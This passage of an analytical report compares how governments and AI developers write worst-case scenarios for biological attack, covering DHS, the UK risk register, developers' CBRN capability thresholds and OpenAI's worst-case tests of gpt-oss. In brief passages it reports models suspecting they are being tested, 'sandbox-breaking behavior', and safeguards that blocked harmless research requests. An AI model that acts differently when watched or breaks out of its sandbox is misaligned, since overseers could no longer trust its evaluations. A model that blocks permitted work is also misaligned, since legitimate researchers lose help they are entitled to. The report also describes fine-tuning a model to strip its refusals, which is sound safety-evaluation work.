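DHS and the committee also disagreed about how to present the results. DHS set the total risk from all agents at 100 and gave each agent a share, which the committee said hid information that officials needed. If a new hospital programme halved the expected deaths from every agent, for example, each agent's share would stay the same, and an official comparing charts from before and after the programme would see no improvement. DHS replied that the White House wanted relative risk, and that removing the scaling would take the "push of a button".

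DHS acknowledged an error in its equation for the number of attacks a group would carry out before the authorities stopped it. The error affected every agent alike, so the scaling kept it from changing the shares. DHS said the results would have been off by a factor of two without the scaling, while the committee's draft had put the effect at an order of magnitude.

The draft advised against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected the faults in it. A year earlier, the same committee had called the method "adequate but incomplete". After the final review came out in September 2008, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions, which were due every two years.

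By 2011 the department was taking its figures for biological attack from an Integrated Terrorism Risk Assessment, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The assessment's estimates of likelihood and harm are secret, so outsiders cannot check how much an adaptive attacker changes them.

### The reasonable worst-case scenario

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), was published on 14 July. For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes".

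An older internal guide, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), explains how officials decided which risks to exclude. A proposed risk had to be a civil emergency or a serious threat to national security, and harmful enough to challenge the government. It also had to differ from the risks already on the list, because officials aimed to represent the range of possible emergencies rather than list every one.

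The test of likelihood came in two versions. In general, there had to be evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that the event would occur in the next year. For an attack, officials could instead show credible evidence that someone had the intent and the ability to carry it out and that the country was vulnerable to it. (Elsewhere the guide converts 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001 per cent, but the correct figure is 0.001 per cent. An official who relied on the percentage would have set the limit at 1 in 10 million, a hundred times lower.)

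Under the second version, officials did not have to estimate the frequency of something that may never have happened. They could also leave out an attack, however harmful, if they knew of nobody able to carry it out. The guide partly addressed this by listing a change in an attacker's capability as a reason to add or revise a risk.

### From a description to a score

Each risk belongs to a government department, which writes the scenario from sources such as intelligence reports, data and past events. The internal guide specified a "challenging yet plausible" version with enough detail to estimate the consequences. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the process, could challenge the draft. Panels of specialists, including one on CBRN threats, reviewed the risks that affected the most departments.

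The department then scores the scenario for impact and likelihood. Impact covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and the loss of essential services. For accidents and natural hazards, likelihood means the chance of the scenario occurring at least once in five years. For attacks the period is two years, because threats from people can change faster. Officials weigh attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and combine the three judgements into one percentage. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives these scales:

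| Score | Deaths | Chance of occurring in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | Under 0.2% |
| 2 | 9–40 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 41–200 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Over 1,000 | Over 25% |

The scales are coarse at the extremes, where the worst biological attacks would fall. An attack that kills 1,100 people gets the same score for deaths as one that kills a million, and an attack with a 1 in 600 chance over two years gets the same score for likelihood as one with a 1 in 50,000 chance. This matters little to an official who only needs to know that such attacks require a plan, but it would be a serious problem for anyone calculating expected harm from the published scores.

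### How the register treats biological attack

The register's public entries combine biological attacks with chemical, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) ones. The 2025 edition divided CBRN attacks by size and rated the impact of smaller ones as limited, medium ones as moderate and larger ones as catastrophic. The government gave smaller and medium attacks each a 5 to 25 per cent chance of occurring within two years. The 2026 guide lists CBRN attacks among the country's most significant risks, again with three entries, one of which it rates as catastrophic.

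Readers cannot use these scores to work out the risk from a particular biological agent. To protect sensitive information, the government plots each group of scenarios at their average score. If one scenario scores 5 for impact and two others score 2, the group appears as a 3, so the chart does not show the impact of the most severe of these worst-case scenarios. Officials with access to the classified version can see the scenarios separately.

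Local planners sometimes publish more. The London Fire Brigade's *Summary of Changes to High and Very High London Risk Register* (2025) lists a biological attack in an open urban area as a separate risk and rates it very high.

According to *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, an entry in the Cabinet Office's 2023 National Risk Register, terrorists in Britain are more likely to use knives, vehicles or improvised explosives, but the government cannot rule out a CBRN attack.

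The assessment covers AI indirectly. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that develops over years, and departments must now show how chronic risks could make sudden emergencies worse. To illustrate AI's effect on attackers, the 2026 guide uses the example of cyber attacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch. It doesn't give a comparable example for biology.

### One pandemic for every plan

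Until 2023, the register's pandemic scenario was a disease similar to influenza. Before Covid-19, the government reasoned that any new disease that spreads through the air would share influenza's main features, so a plan for one would largely work for the others.

In December 2021 a House of Lords committee on extreme risks criticised the government's risk assessment as too centralised and opaque. In July 2024 the Covid-19 Inquiry's first report concluded that planners had relied too heavily on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, and had prepared to cope with its consequences more than to prevent them. The scenario was meant to be an outer limit for planning, but officials had in effect treated it as a prediction that the disease would be influenza and that the deaths would happen whatever the government did.

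A more severe influenza scenario would not have solved this problem, since two diseases that kill the same number of people can require different responses. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch made a related point to the National Research Council during its review of the American assessment, in comments that DHS reproduced. After September 2001, several prominent modellers studied how to respond to a smallpox outbreak and reached conflicting conclusions, even though they had excellent data on past epidemics. It took them years to discover that the main cause was their different assumptions about when patients become infectious relative to their symptoms and how fast health authorities would respond. A planner who specifies only the number of victims leaves out both the timing of infectiousness and the speed of the response.

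Planning for a single scenario has a further weakness against deliberate attacks, because an attacker who knows the plan has a reason to choose something it doesn't cover, whereas a natural disease differs from the plan only by chance.

The government responded to the inquiry in January 2025. In the foreword to that month's register, the minister responsible, Pat McFadden, accepted that the country had not been as prepared as it should have been. Officials would use several varied scenarios when one was not enough to assess a risk, collect evidence on the effects on vulnerable people, and update assessments whenever new evidence appeared. McFadden also said that outside experts had examined the classified assessments.

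Some of the changes had begun earlier. The Cabinet Office traces its 2023 revision of the method to a review by the Royal Academy of Engineering and says the Lords inquiry also informed it. Under the old internal guide, the government assessed every kind of risk over the next two years. It now assesses accidents and natural hazards over the next five.

The public register uses several scenarios for some risks and one for others. Flooding has three, for the coast, rivers and surface water. The 2026 guide gives a single pandemic scenario, in which an unknown disease makes up to half the population ill, though it adds that the true share could be higher or lower. The government now says explicitly that its scenarios are not predictions, including in *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, the Cabinet Office's announcement of the 2026 edition. That may help readers,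 but it does not give planners a second scenario to test their plans against.

### Where each method places the judgement

American analysts used most of their judgement in estimating probabilities, while British officials use much of theirs in deciding what is plausible. Suppose two versions of an attack are possible over the next two years. One has a 2 per cent chance and would kill 500 people, and the other has a 0.02 per cent chance and would kill 50,000. Each accounts for ten expected deaths, and an analyst using an event tree includes both and adds them to get 20.

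A British official who writes a single scenario must choose between the smaller attack, which scores 4 for deaths and 3 for likelihood, and the larger one, which scores 5 and 1. Either could be the reasonable worst case, depending on whether the official considers a 0.02 per cent chance "highly unlikely". Officials who agree on the facts could therefore put the same threat in two different places on the chart. Writing both scenarios would avoid this, which is a good reason for the government's move towards using more than one.

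The two methods overlap, because both require people to choose what to assess and to estimate how likely it is. Someone had to choose the 28 agents in the American tree, and no probability in the tree could correct for an agent left out. British officials still have to estimate how likely their scenario is, and for an attack they rely on much the same intelligence as the American experts did.

Neither approach automatically accounts for attackers who adapt. If Britain protects one kind of target, officials can lower the estimated vulnerability in that scenario, but someone must also notice that attackers may now prefer another target, and raise the estimated likelihood of an attack on it. Frequent updates make this easier, provided that one official reviews both scenarios together.

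Mistakes are easier to trace in a tree. If an expert sets a branch at 1 per cent and later evidence suggests 10, an analyst can change the figure and see how the results move. When officials reject a scenario as implausible, they don't score it, so there is no figure to correct. The internal British guide addressed this with a list of "risks under review", which included risks that had fallen below the 1 in 100,000 limit and risks with too little evidence to assess, so that officials could reconsider them.

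## The threat scenarios behind AI developers' capability thresholds

Whereas a British official writes a scenario and then scores it, an AI developer builds one into a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which a model needs stronger safeguards. If the threshold is that a model can help a beginner make a known weapon, the developer has already chosen the attacker and the type of agent, and testers only have to find out whether a particular model meets it. Developers therefore make most of their choices about the worst case before testing starts, and often before the model exists.

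### The attackers and weapons in each framework

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the new models' abilities and risks, defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

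Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns novel weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic imagines a well-resourced team that, without the model, would have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. The model crosses the threshold if the team could instead use it to design and deploy a new agent from beginning to end.

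The thresholds in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework follow a similar pattern. A model is High if it gives beginners with a basic relevant background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. In the second case, the attacker's skill no longer matters. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

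The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a single threshold for CBRN misuse. A model reaches the threshold if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift in a set of reference scenarios to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

| Threshold | Attacker | Type of agent | Severity threshold | Baseline for the model's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
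| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Known | "Catastrophic", with no number | None in the definition; some of Anthropic's trials used the internet |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Novel | "Catastrophic", with no number | The specialist the team would otherwise need |
| OpenAI High | Beginners with a basic relevant background | Known | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Tools available in 2021 |
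| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or no skilled person at all | Novel, or also regulated if the model works alone | As for High | None in the definition |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Any CBRN weapon | "Severe scale", with no number | What the actors could do without the model |

The severity thresholds are hard to compare. A weapon that could kill 200 people would exceed California's legal threshold of 50 victims but fall far short of OpenAI's. In Google DeepMind's wording, "severe scale" could describe either the attack or the expected harm. If a model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, the attack would be severe, but the additional expected harm would be ten deaths.

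How much a model appears to help an attacker can depend as much on the baseline as on who the attacker is. Suppose beginners complete 10 per cent of a set of planning tasks with the tools of 2021, 30 per cent with last year's public chatbots and 35 per cent with a new model. The new model adds 25 percentage points against OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline but only 5 against last year's chatbots.

Anthropic has sometimes directly measured how much more its models help people than the internet alone. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the company gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, listed no comparable trial by OpenAI or Google DeepMind at that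 time.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions cover beginners and people developing novel weapons, but they leave out some combinations, such as a trained biologist who wants to make a known agent. Safeguards designed for beginners would probably block many of this person's requests too, but a test with beginners wouldn't show how much the model helps a trained biologist. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development". That wording doesn't establish that the scientists intended harm, but it suggests that developers should include trained users among the attackers they consider.

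### Treating a threshold as reached

A test rarely shows beyond doubt that a model has or hasn't reached one of these thresholds. OpenAI faced this problem in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe biological harm. It treated the model as High capability anyway and switched on the corresponding safeguards.

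This is precautionary classification: if a developer cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it acts as though the model has. Anthropic had done the same two months earlier with Claude Opus 4. Its *System card* (2025) reported that the company could not rule out the level of uplift that called for its ASL-3 safeguards, a stronger set of protections, and Anthropic released the model with them. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed the company to keep its ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

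Precautionary classification does not change the threat scenario, whereas assuming a worst case does. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if beginners who use it can complete 40 per cent of a set of tasks. In a small trial they complete 30 per cent, with a plausible range of 10 to 50. A cautious developer treats the threshold as reached because the range includes 40, even though the best estimate is below it. The scenario still involves a beginner and a known biological agent. A developer that assumed a worst case would change the conditions, for example by testing experts or by retraining the model for misuse, as OpenAI did with its open-weight model gpt-oss.

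The two approaches also respond differently to new evidence. If a larger trial narrows the range to between 20 and 35 per cent, the developer no longer needs to treat the model as dangerous to beginners. But more trials with beginners would not show how much an expert could do. A developer can therefore be cautious about an uncertain result in a mild scenario, or demand firm proof in a severe one, so the word "precautionary" does not indicate how severe the scenario was.

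Google DeepMind's framework provides for alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, it may reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. The alert gives the developer time to prepare, but someone still has to choose how far below the real threshold to set it.

The burden of precaution falls largely on legitimate researchers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes block harmless requests. Precaution can also make developers less curious about what their models can do. Anthropic notes that once it has the necessary protections in place, it may go into less detail on whether a model has really crossed the threshold. This is a reasonable use of limited testing time, but over several generations of models, the public may never learn when models went from possibly crossing the threshold to actually crossing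 it.

### How Mythos 5 could give significant uplift and stay below CB-2

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model to the public as Fable 5, with additional filters for biology and cybersecurity, and to a small number of trusted partners as Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. The company treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, although it found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model did, and the decision about CB-2 was harder.

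In the card's summary, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it did not cross CB-2. These statements are consistent because CB-2 depends on whether a model can replace a specialist, and a model can help a team a great deal without doing that. Suppose a well-funded team has a 5 per cent chance of developing a new weapon without a world-leading specialist and a 40 per cent chance with one. A model that raises the 5 per cent to 15 triples the team's chances but helps much less than the specialist would.

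Most people worried about biological attacks would care about that tripling. It would count directly toward a threshold based on additional expected harm, like Google DeepMind's, but under Anthropic's definition it is only a sign that the model may be approaching the specialist's level.

The evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached that level came mainly from a crop-protection exercise. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered plant disease. Three pairs included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without one outperformed all three specialist pairs in scientific quality and feasibility. Independent graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

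Anthropic concluded that access to the model seemed to have cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result is striking, but it comes from only six teams. If all six had been equally good, non-specialists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team also had the model, so the exercise could not show that the specialists would have won without it. And the participants were defending a crop, which requires some but not all of the skills needed to design a weapon.

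Other results were consistent with this. Specialists who probed the model called it the strongest they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have asked a consultant to do. In one automated test, the model predicted the properties of unpublished RNA sequences more accurately than 90 per cent of the skilled human participants. Anthropic considers this kind of ability necessary but not sufficient for designing novel biological sequences.

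However, Mythos 5 showed weaknesses in judgement. It recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It tended to make plans too complicated and too optimistic, and it sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but continued with it anyway. In a separate trial, five teams of three drew up plans for a catastrophic attack. Each team had a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but scrutiny revealed critical gaps in every plan.

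That trial had a weaker baseline than the 2025 trial. Anthropic describes a group with only internet access for its chemistry trial, but not for the biological one, so the reported uplift depends on the teams' own estimates of how they would have done without the model. The critical gaps could mean that the model cannot replace a specialist, or that three people needed more time.

### Where judgement decided the case

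Anthropic gave two general reasons for discounting the model's good results. AI systems tend to do worse in real work than in well-defined tests, a pattern the company knows best from software engineering. People also need considerable skill in science and in using language models to get the best results from a model.

The second reason is persuasive for CB-1, where the attackers are beginners, but less so for CB-2, because a well-resourced team could hire people with those skills. Anthropic also expects better software and prompting to reduce some of the weaknesses its testers found, such as invented citations. These reasons therefore make it less likely that a typical user would get dangerous help, but they are weaker evidence about the attacker the threshold describes.

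The company also had to decide how much expertise the model must replace. It found that Mythos 5 "does not substitute for most forms of world-class human expertise", but that substitution might now be possible "in a few areas". The attacker in CB-2 is a team that lacks one of a small number of specialists, so the model might be enough if the missing specialist worked in one of those areas. Anthropic seems to have required the model to perform well across the whole project, which fits "end-to-end" in its definition, but another reader could apply the same definition more strictly.

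Anthropic used no formula to combine these findings. Its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision after the specialists wrote up their analysis and colleagues commented on it. Anthropic called the decision "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models and placed Mythos 5 near the threshold.

Anthropic took a precautionary approach to classification for CB-1, treating doubt as a reason to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. For CB-2, it made its best judgement and announced that the model had not crossed the threshold. It still added new filters to Fable 5 that restricted frontier biological research, and it planned to give vetted researchers access to the model's full abilities.

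Those filters don't help if someone steals the model. Anthropic thought a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of obtaining the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, but it did not believe such states were making this a priority. Its overall estimate was that the catastrophic risk from novel weapons was low but higher than for any earlier model. That estimate therefore depended partly on what it believed about these states' intentions. British officials also judge an attacker's intent, but they can draw on secret intelligence.

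### From Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic made the same decision for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, placing it above CB-1 and below CB-2, a judgement it said it held "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, on 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported the same judgement for that model. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying.

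Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), a public summary of its model reports, states that Opus 5.5 struggled to generate new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the subject did not notice. These errors matter for the scenario because a team that needs a specialist to check the model's work has not replaced the specialist. Anthropic kept the expanded biological safeguards it had introduced with Fable 5.

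Anthropic classified its smaller models by comparing them with more capable ones. Sonnet 5.5 was less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, so Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 could not have reached CB-2 if Opus 5.5 had not. It classified Haiku 5.5 in the same way and ran only automated tests of its abilities in this area. The Boston assessors reasoned similarly about their bounding scenarios when they argued that a hurricane could do no more damage than an earthquake. Anthropic's reasoning depends on the weaker model being weaker at every relevant task. Haiku 5.5 did better than two larger models on one part of one RNA test, though it struggled to turn its predictions into designs.

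The smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, also have narrower safeguards. They block attempts to get help with known weapons but do not have the broader restrictions on biological research that apply to Opus 5.5. All three models are officially above CB-1 and below CB-2, so Anthropic is distinguishing between levels of danger that the thresholds do not separate.

In November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again without triggering CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes results from a new exercise with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In the first scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without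 the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and a team of specialists wrote the best one.

This is the opposite of the result of the crop exercise in June, when non-specialists did best. The change shows how much the strongest evidence on CB-2 can depend on the choice of exercise. Because the tasks were different, it doesn't show that the models have become worse substitutes for specialists, and the 15 days can't be compared with the June estimate of 40 to 95 days.

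Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not explained what result would have led to a different one. His criticism also applies to the June card. Anthropic had set numerical benchmarks for its automated tests, and Mythos 5 exceeded several of them, but that did not settle the classification. A developer that does not state in advance what results would change its decision can always find the latest evidence insufficient, even if it is trying to be fair.

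Testing conditions may also be getting worse. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that suspicions of being tested appeared more often in the new models' output than in that of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In early testing, Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than the previous version's. The company says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, they are blocking fewer researchers with harmless requests.

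### Separating the environment from the attacker and the model

Capability thresholds describe the attacker and the model's ability in one sentence. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in China, analyses the two separately. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a consultancy, and a technical report that applied the framework to leading models. The method covers the environment in which people use a model, the source of the threat, and the ability that would enable the harm.

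Analyzing a model's ability, its environment and the threat separately makes a risk assessment easier to update. For example, a company might test a model that gives expert advice on laboratory work, offer it only to hospitals through a monitored service, and later decide to publish the weights. Most of the test results would still hold, because the model's ability wouldn't have changed. But the environment would no longer include monitoring, and the threat would now come from anyone with enough computing power. An assessor who had recorded only a verdict of "low risk" would have to work out which part of it to discard. With separate analyses, the assessor could see at once that those of the environment and the threat were out of date.

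The laboratory uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark risks it considers intolerable. No model it tested crossed a red line. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, which is another form of precautionary classification. It acknowledged that ability tests alone could not complete the scenario, and said that stronger claims would require detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment.

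Anthropic's June decision covered the same three parts, since it considered the filters, possible theft and the intentions of states as well as the test results. The Shanghai method makes the assumption behind a verdict easier to find, but someone still has to choose which attackers and environments to analyse. The three parts also affect one another, so an assessor who reviews each part alone could miss a growing risk. For example, a more capable model may attract attackers who had no interest in the previous model.

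### Companies that write and judge their own scenarios

The most common objection to these thresholds is that the developer writes the scenario, runs the tests and announces the result. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, an online discussion of the 2024 policy, one participant objected that the chief executive makes the decision and has a strong incentive to release the model. Another replied that, as they understood the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer only approve or reject a report arguing that the model is still below a threshold. This limits the chief executive's discretion, but the people who write the report work for the same company.

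Anthropic has since given some of the control to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a page that records the policy's changes, an April 2026 revision allows the trust to request outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which cover all of its models together. The trust can also approve the choice of reviewers.

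*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the September decision, agrees that the model probably does not reach CB-2, but objects that the verdict rests on subjective evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts. It found no sign that Anthropic had sought an independent outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although the company had sought one for other risks. The reviewers also suspect that one automated test understated the model's ability, because they estimate that the human participants had 2 to 10 times more resources. They recommend giving a third party access to the unpublished data, as the research group SecureBio had for a recent Risk Report.

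A second objection is that the company can change the threshold. Version 3.3 of the policy took effect on 26 May 2026, two weeks before the Mythos 5 card, and revised the definition of CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms, the earlier definition focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one required the model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

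The new wording could have determined the outcome in June. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could probably speed up the work of well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of success. That finding would have been a strong argument that the model had crossed a threshold based on assisting such teams, but it was compatible with the model not having crossed one based on substitution.

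Anthropic describes the revision as a clarification that tracks the danger more closely. One argument for it is that almost any useful research tool helps experts at least a little, and a threshold that every good model crosses cannot guide decisions about safeguards. The company also publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the new threshold. Nothing in these documents shows that the company changed the wording to obtain a particular result, but that would have been easier to rule out if Anthropic had also said whether Mythos 5 met the old definition.

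Frequent revision can add to a developer's obligations. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, which widened the range of attackers it had to consider.

In 2024, IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's comparison of company policies with British government guidance, argued that Anthropic's thresholds at the time probably allowed too much risk. It also criticised the company for sometimes defining risk in relative terms, as in a tentative misuse threshold that compared the risk from AI with the risk that existed without it. Under such a rule, a developer could add as much risk as already existed, and the permitted amount would grow if the world became more dangerous for other reasons.

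Developers do not publish the full attack plans that their testers produce, and they often describe the agents and tasks only in general terms. They argue that a detailed account of how a model helped would itself help an attacker. This is a convincing reason to withhold the plans, but a less convincing one to withhold facts such as the number of experts, the choice of control group or the result that would have triggered a threshold, since none of these would help anyone make a weapon. Several criticisms of the September decision concern these facts. A reviewer like SecureBio can read the hazardous material in confidence and publish only a conclusion.

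Outsiders also depend on the company to report whether its safeguards were working. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters for biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). The company also downgraded a verdict it had given in February. The disclosure is evidence that Anthropic will publish embarrassing findings about itself. It also means that any scenario that assumed the filters were always on was wrong about these contractors for 11 months.

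## OpenAI's worst-case estimate for an open-weight model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer see what people ask or switch failed filters back on, as it can when the model runs only on computers it controls. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could ban the accounts it reported in September partly because its models are closed. A published model keeps its refusal training, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can undo that training much more easily in an open model than in a closed one. The developer also cannot make sure that safety updates reach every copy, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes.

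It is pessimistic to assume that an attacker has an unprotected copy of a closed model, because the attacker must first steal the weights or defeat the safeguards. An attacker can download an open-weight model, so its developer has to evaluate it with the changes an attacker might make.

### The attacker OpenAI assumed

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to find out before release how dangerous the larger model could become. Developers of other recent open models had estimated harm by reporting how often the published version refused unsafe requests. The OpenAI researchers objected that a determined attacker would not use the published version.

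OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b further to stop refusing requests and to do as well as possible on biological tasks, using web browsing. It then asked whether an attacker could raise the model to OpenAI's High threshold, at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and whether releasing the model would add much to what open models could already do. A parallel test covered cybersecurity.

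The assumed attacker had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. This limit is sensible because a group that could build its own model would gain little from downloading OpenAI's. Within that limit, the researchers assumed a highly capable attacker by using OpenAI's own most effective training methods.

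This attacker is not the beginner in the High threshold, but both could be part of the same scenario if one group alters the model and someone else uses it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes this route, in which a professional team removes the safeguards and republishes the model, and ordinary users download the result. A beginner in biology would then need no skill in machine learning.

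### How the altered model scored

OpenAI compared the model with human specialists on five main biological tests. The baselines below come from the study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Human baseline | Altered gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 40%, the average score | Above |
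| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 42%, the median score | Below |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63%, a score one expert in five beat; 80%, the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4%, a score one expert in five beat | Below |

The model was strong at answering written questions but weaker at finding out why a procedure had failed. The published version scored about zero on the long questions because it refused to answer them, so a report based on that version would have missed an ability that exceeded the expert baseline.

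The study mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. The altered model beat o3 by one point on unwritten laboratory knowledge and did worse on the other in-house tests. The model card, which used the final version of gpt-oss instead of the study's nearly final one, shows o3 ahead on that test too. SecureBio ran four further tests and found the two models about level on average. The altered model scored roughly 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1, then the strongest open model available for comparison.

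The altered gpt-oss generally performed as well as or slightly better than three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and clearly better on unpublished procedures. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier.

The researchers had not retrained the rival models or given them the same tools. Uneven caution had similarly distorted the comparison between sites in the first federal draft for the Boston laboratory. Here the uneven treatment worked against OpenAI's own conclusion, because the rivals would presumably have scored higher with the same training and tools, and the real gap was probably smaller than the measured one. But the scores don't measure other reasons to prefer one model, such as ease of use. The larger gpt-oss fits on a single 80-gigabyte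 graphics processor, and the researchers acknowledge that ease of use might affect its marginal risk.

### Two tests that happened to agree

OpenAI tested whether the altered model stayed below High, which is an absolute test, and whether it added much to existing open models, which is a marginal one. The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose the dangerous level is a score of 60 and the best open model scores 40. A new model that scores 58 after tampering passes the absolute test, even though it is 18 points above anything freely available. If the best open model already scores 65, a new one that scores 66 fails the absolute test but adds almost nothing. Because gpt-oss passed both tests, OpenAI did not have to decide which should take priority.

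The absolute result depended on two comparisons, that the altered gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall and that o3 was below High. This is much like a bounding scenario, and it is only as reliable as the judgement that o3 was below High. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods, said o3 was close to the threshold. o3 had beaten the experts' baseline on three of four biological tests. By July 2025 OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High.

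The marginal result depended on timing, because other open models improved during the work while gpt-oss became no safer. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, and when OpenAI added them, it found that they had caught up with gpt-oss. Had it finished earlier, it would have had to defend a lead of 3 to 5 points over the best open model.

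In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers originally wrote that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they wrote instead that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" from the release was limited. That is a larger claim, because they had measured how well a model answers questions and had not measured how much harm people would do with it.

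### What METR's review adds

METR reviewed the method before the release and published its account in October 2025. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement that let OpenAI approve the text. OpenAI asked it to remove one reference to the contents of a confidential draft, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

The reviewers saw an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data and transcripts from tests. The preliminary results and transcripts came from o4-mini, a different model that OpenAI had altered by the same method. The reviewers' suggestions had to be feasible within 14 business days. METR therefore reviewed the experiment's design before OpenAI ran it on gpt-oss, although it also read the published paper afterwards. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

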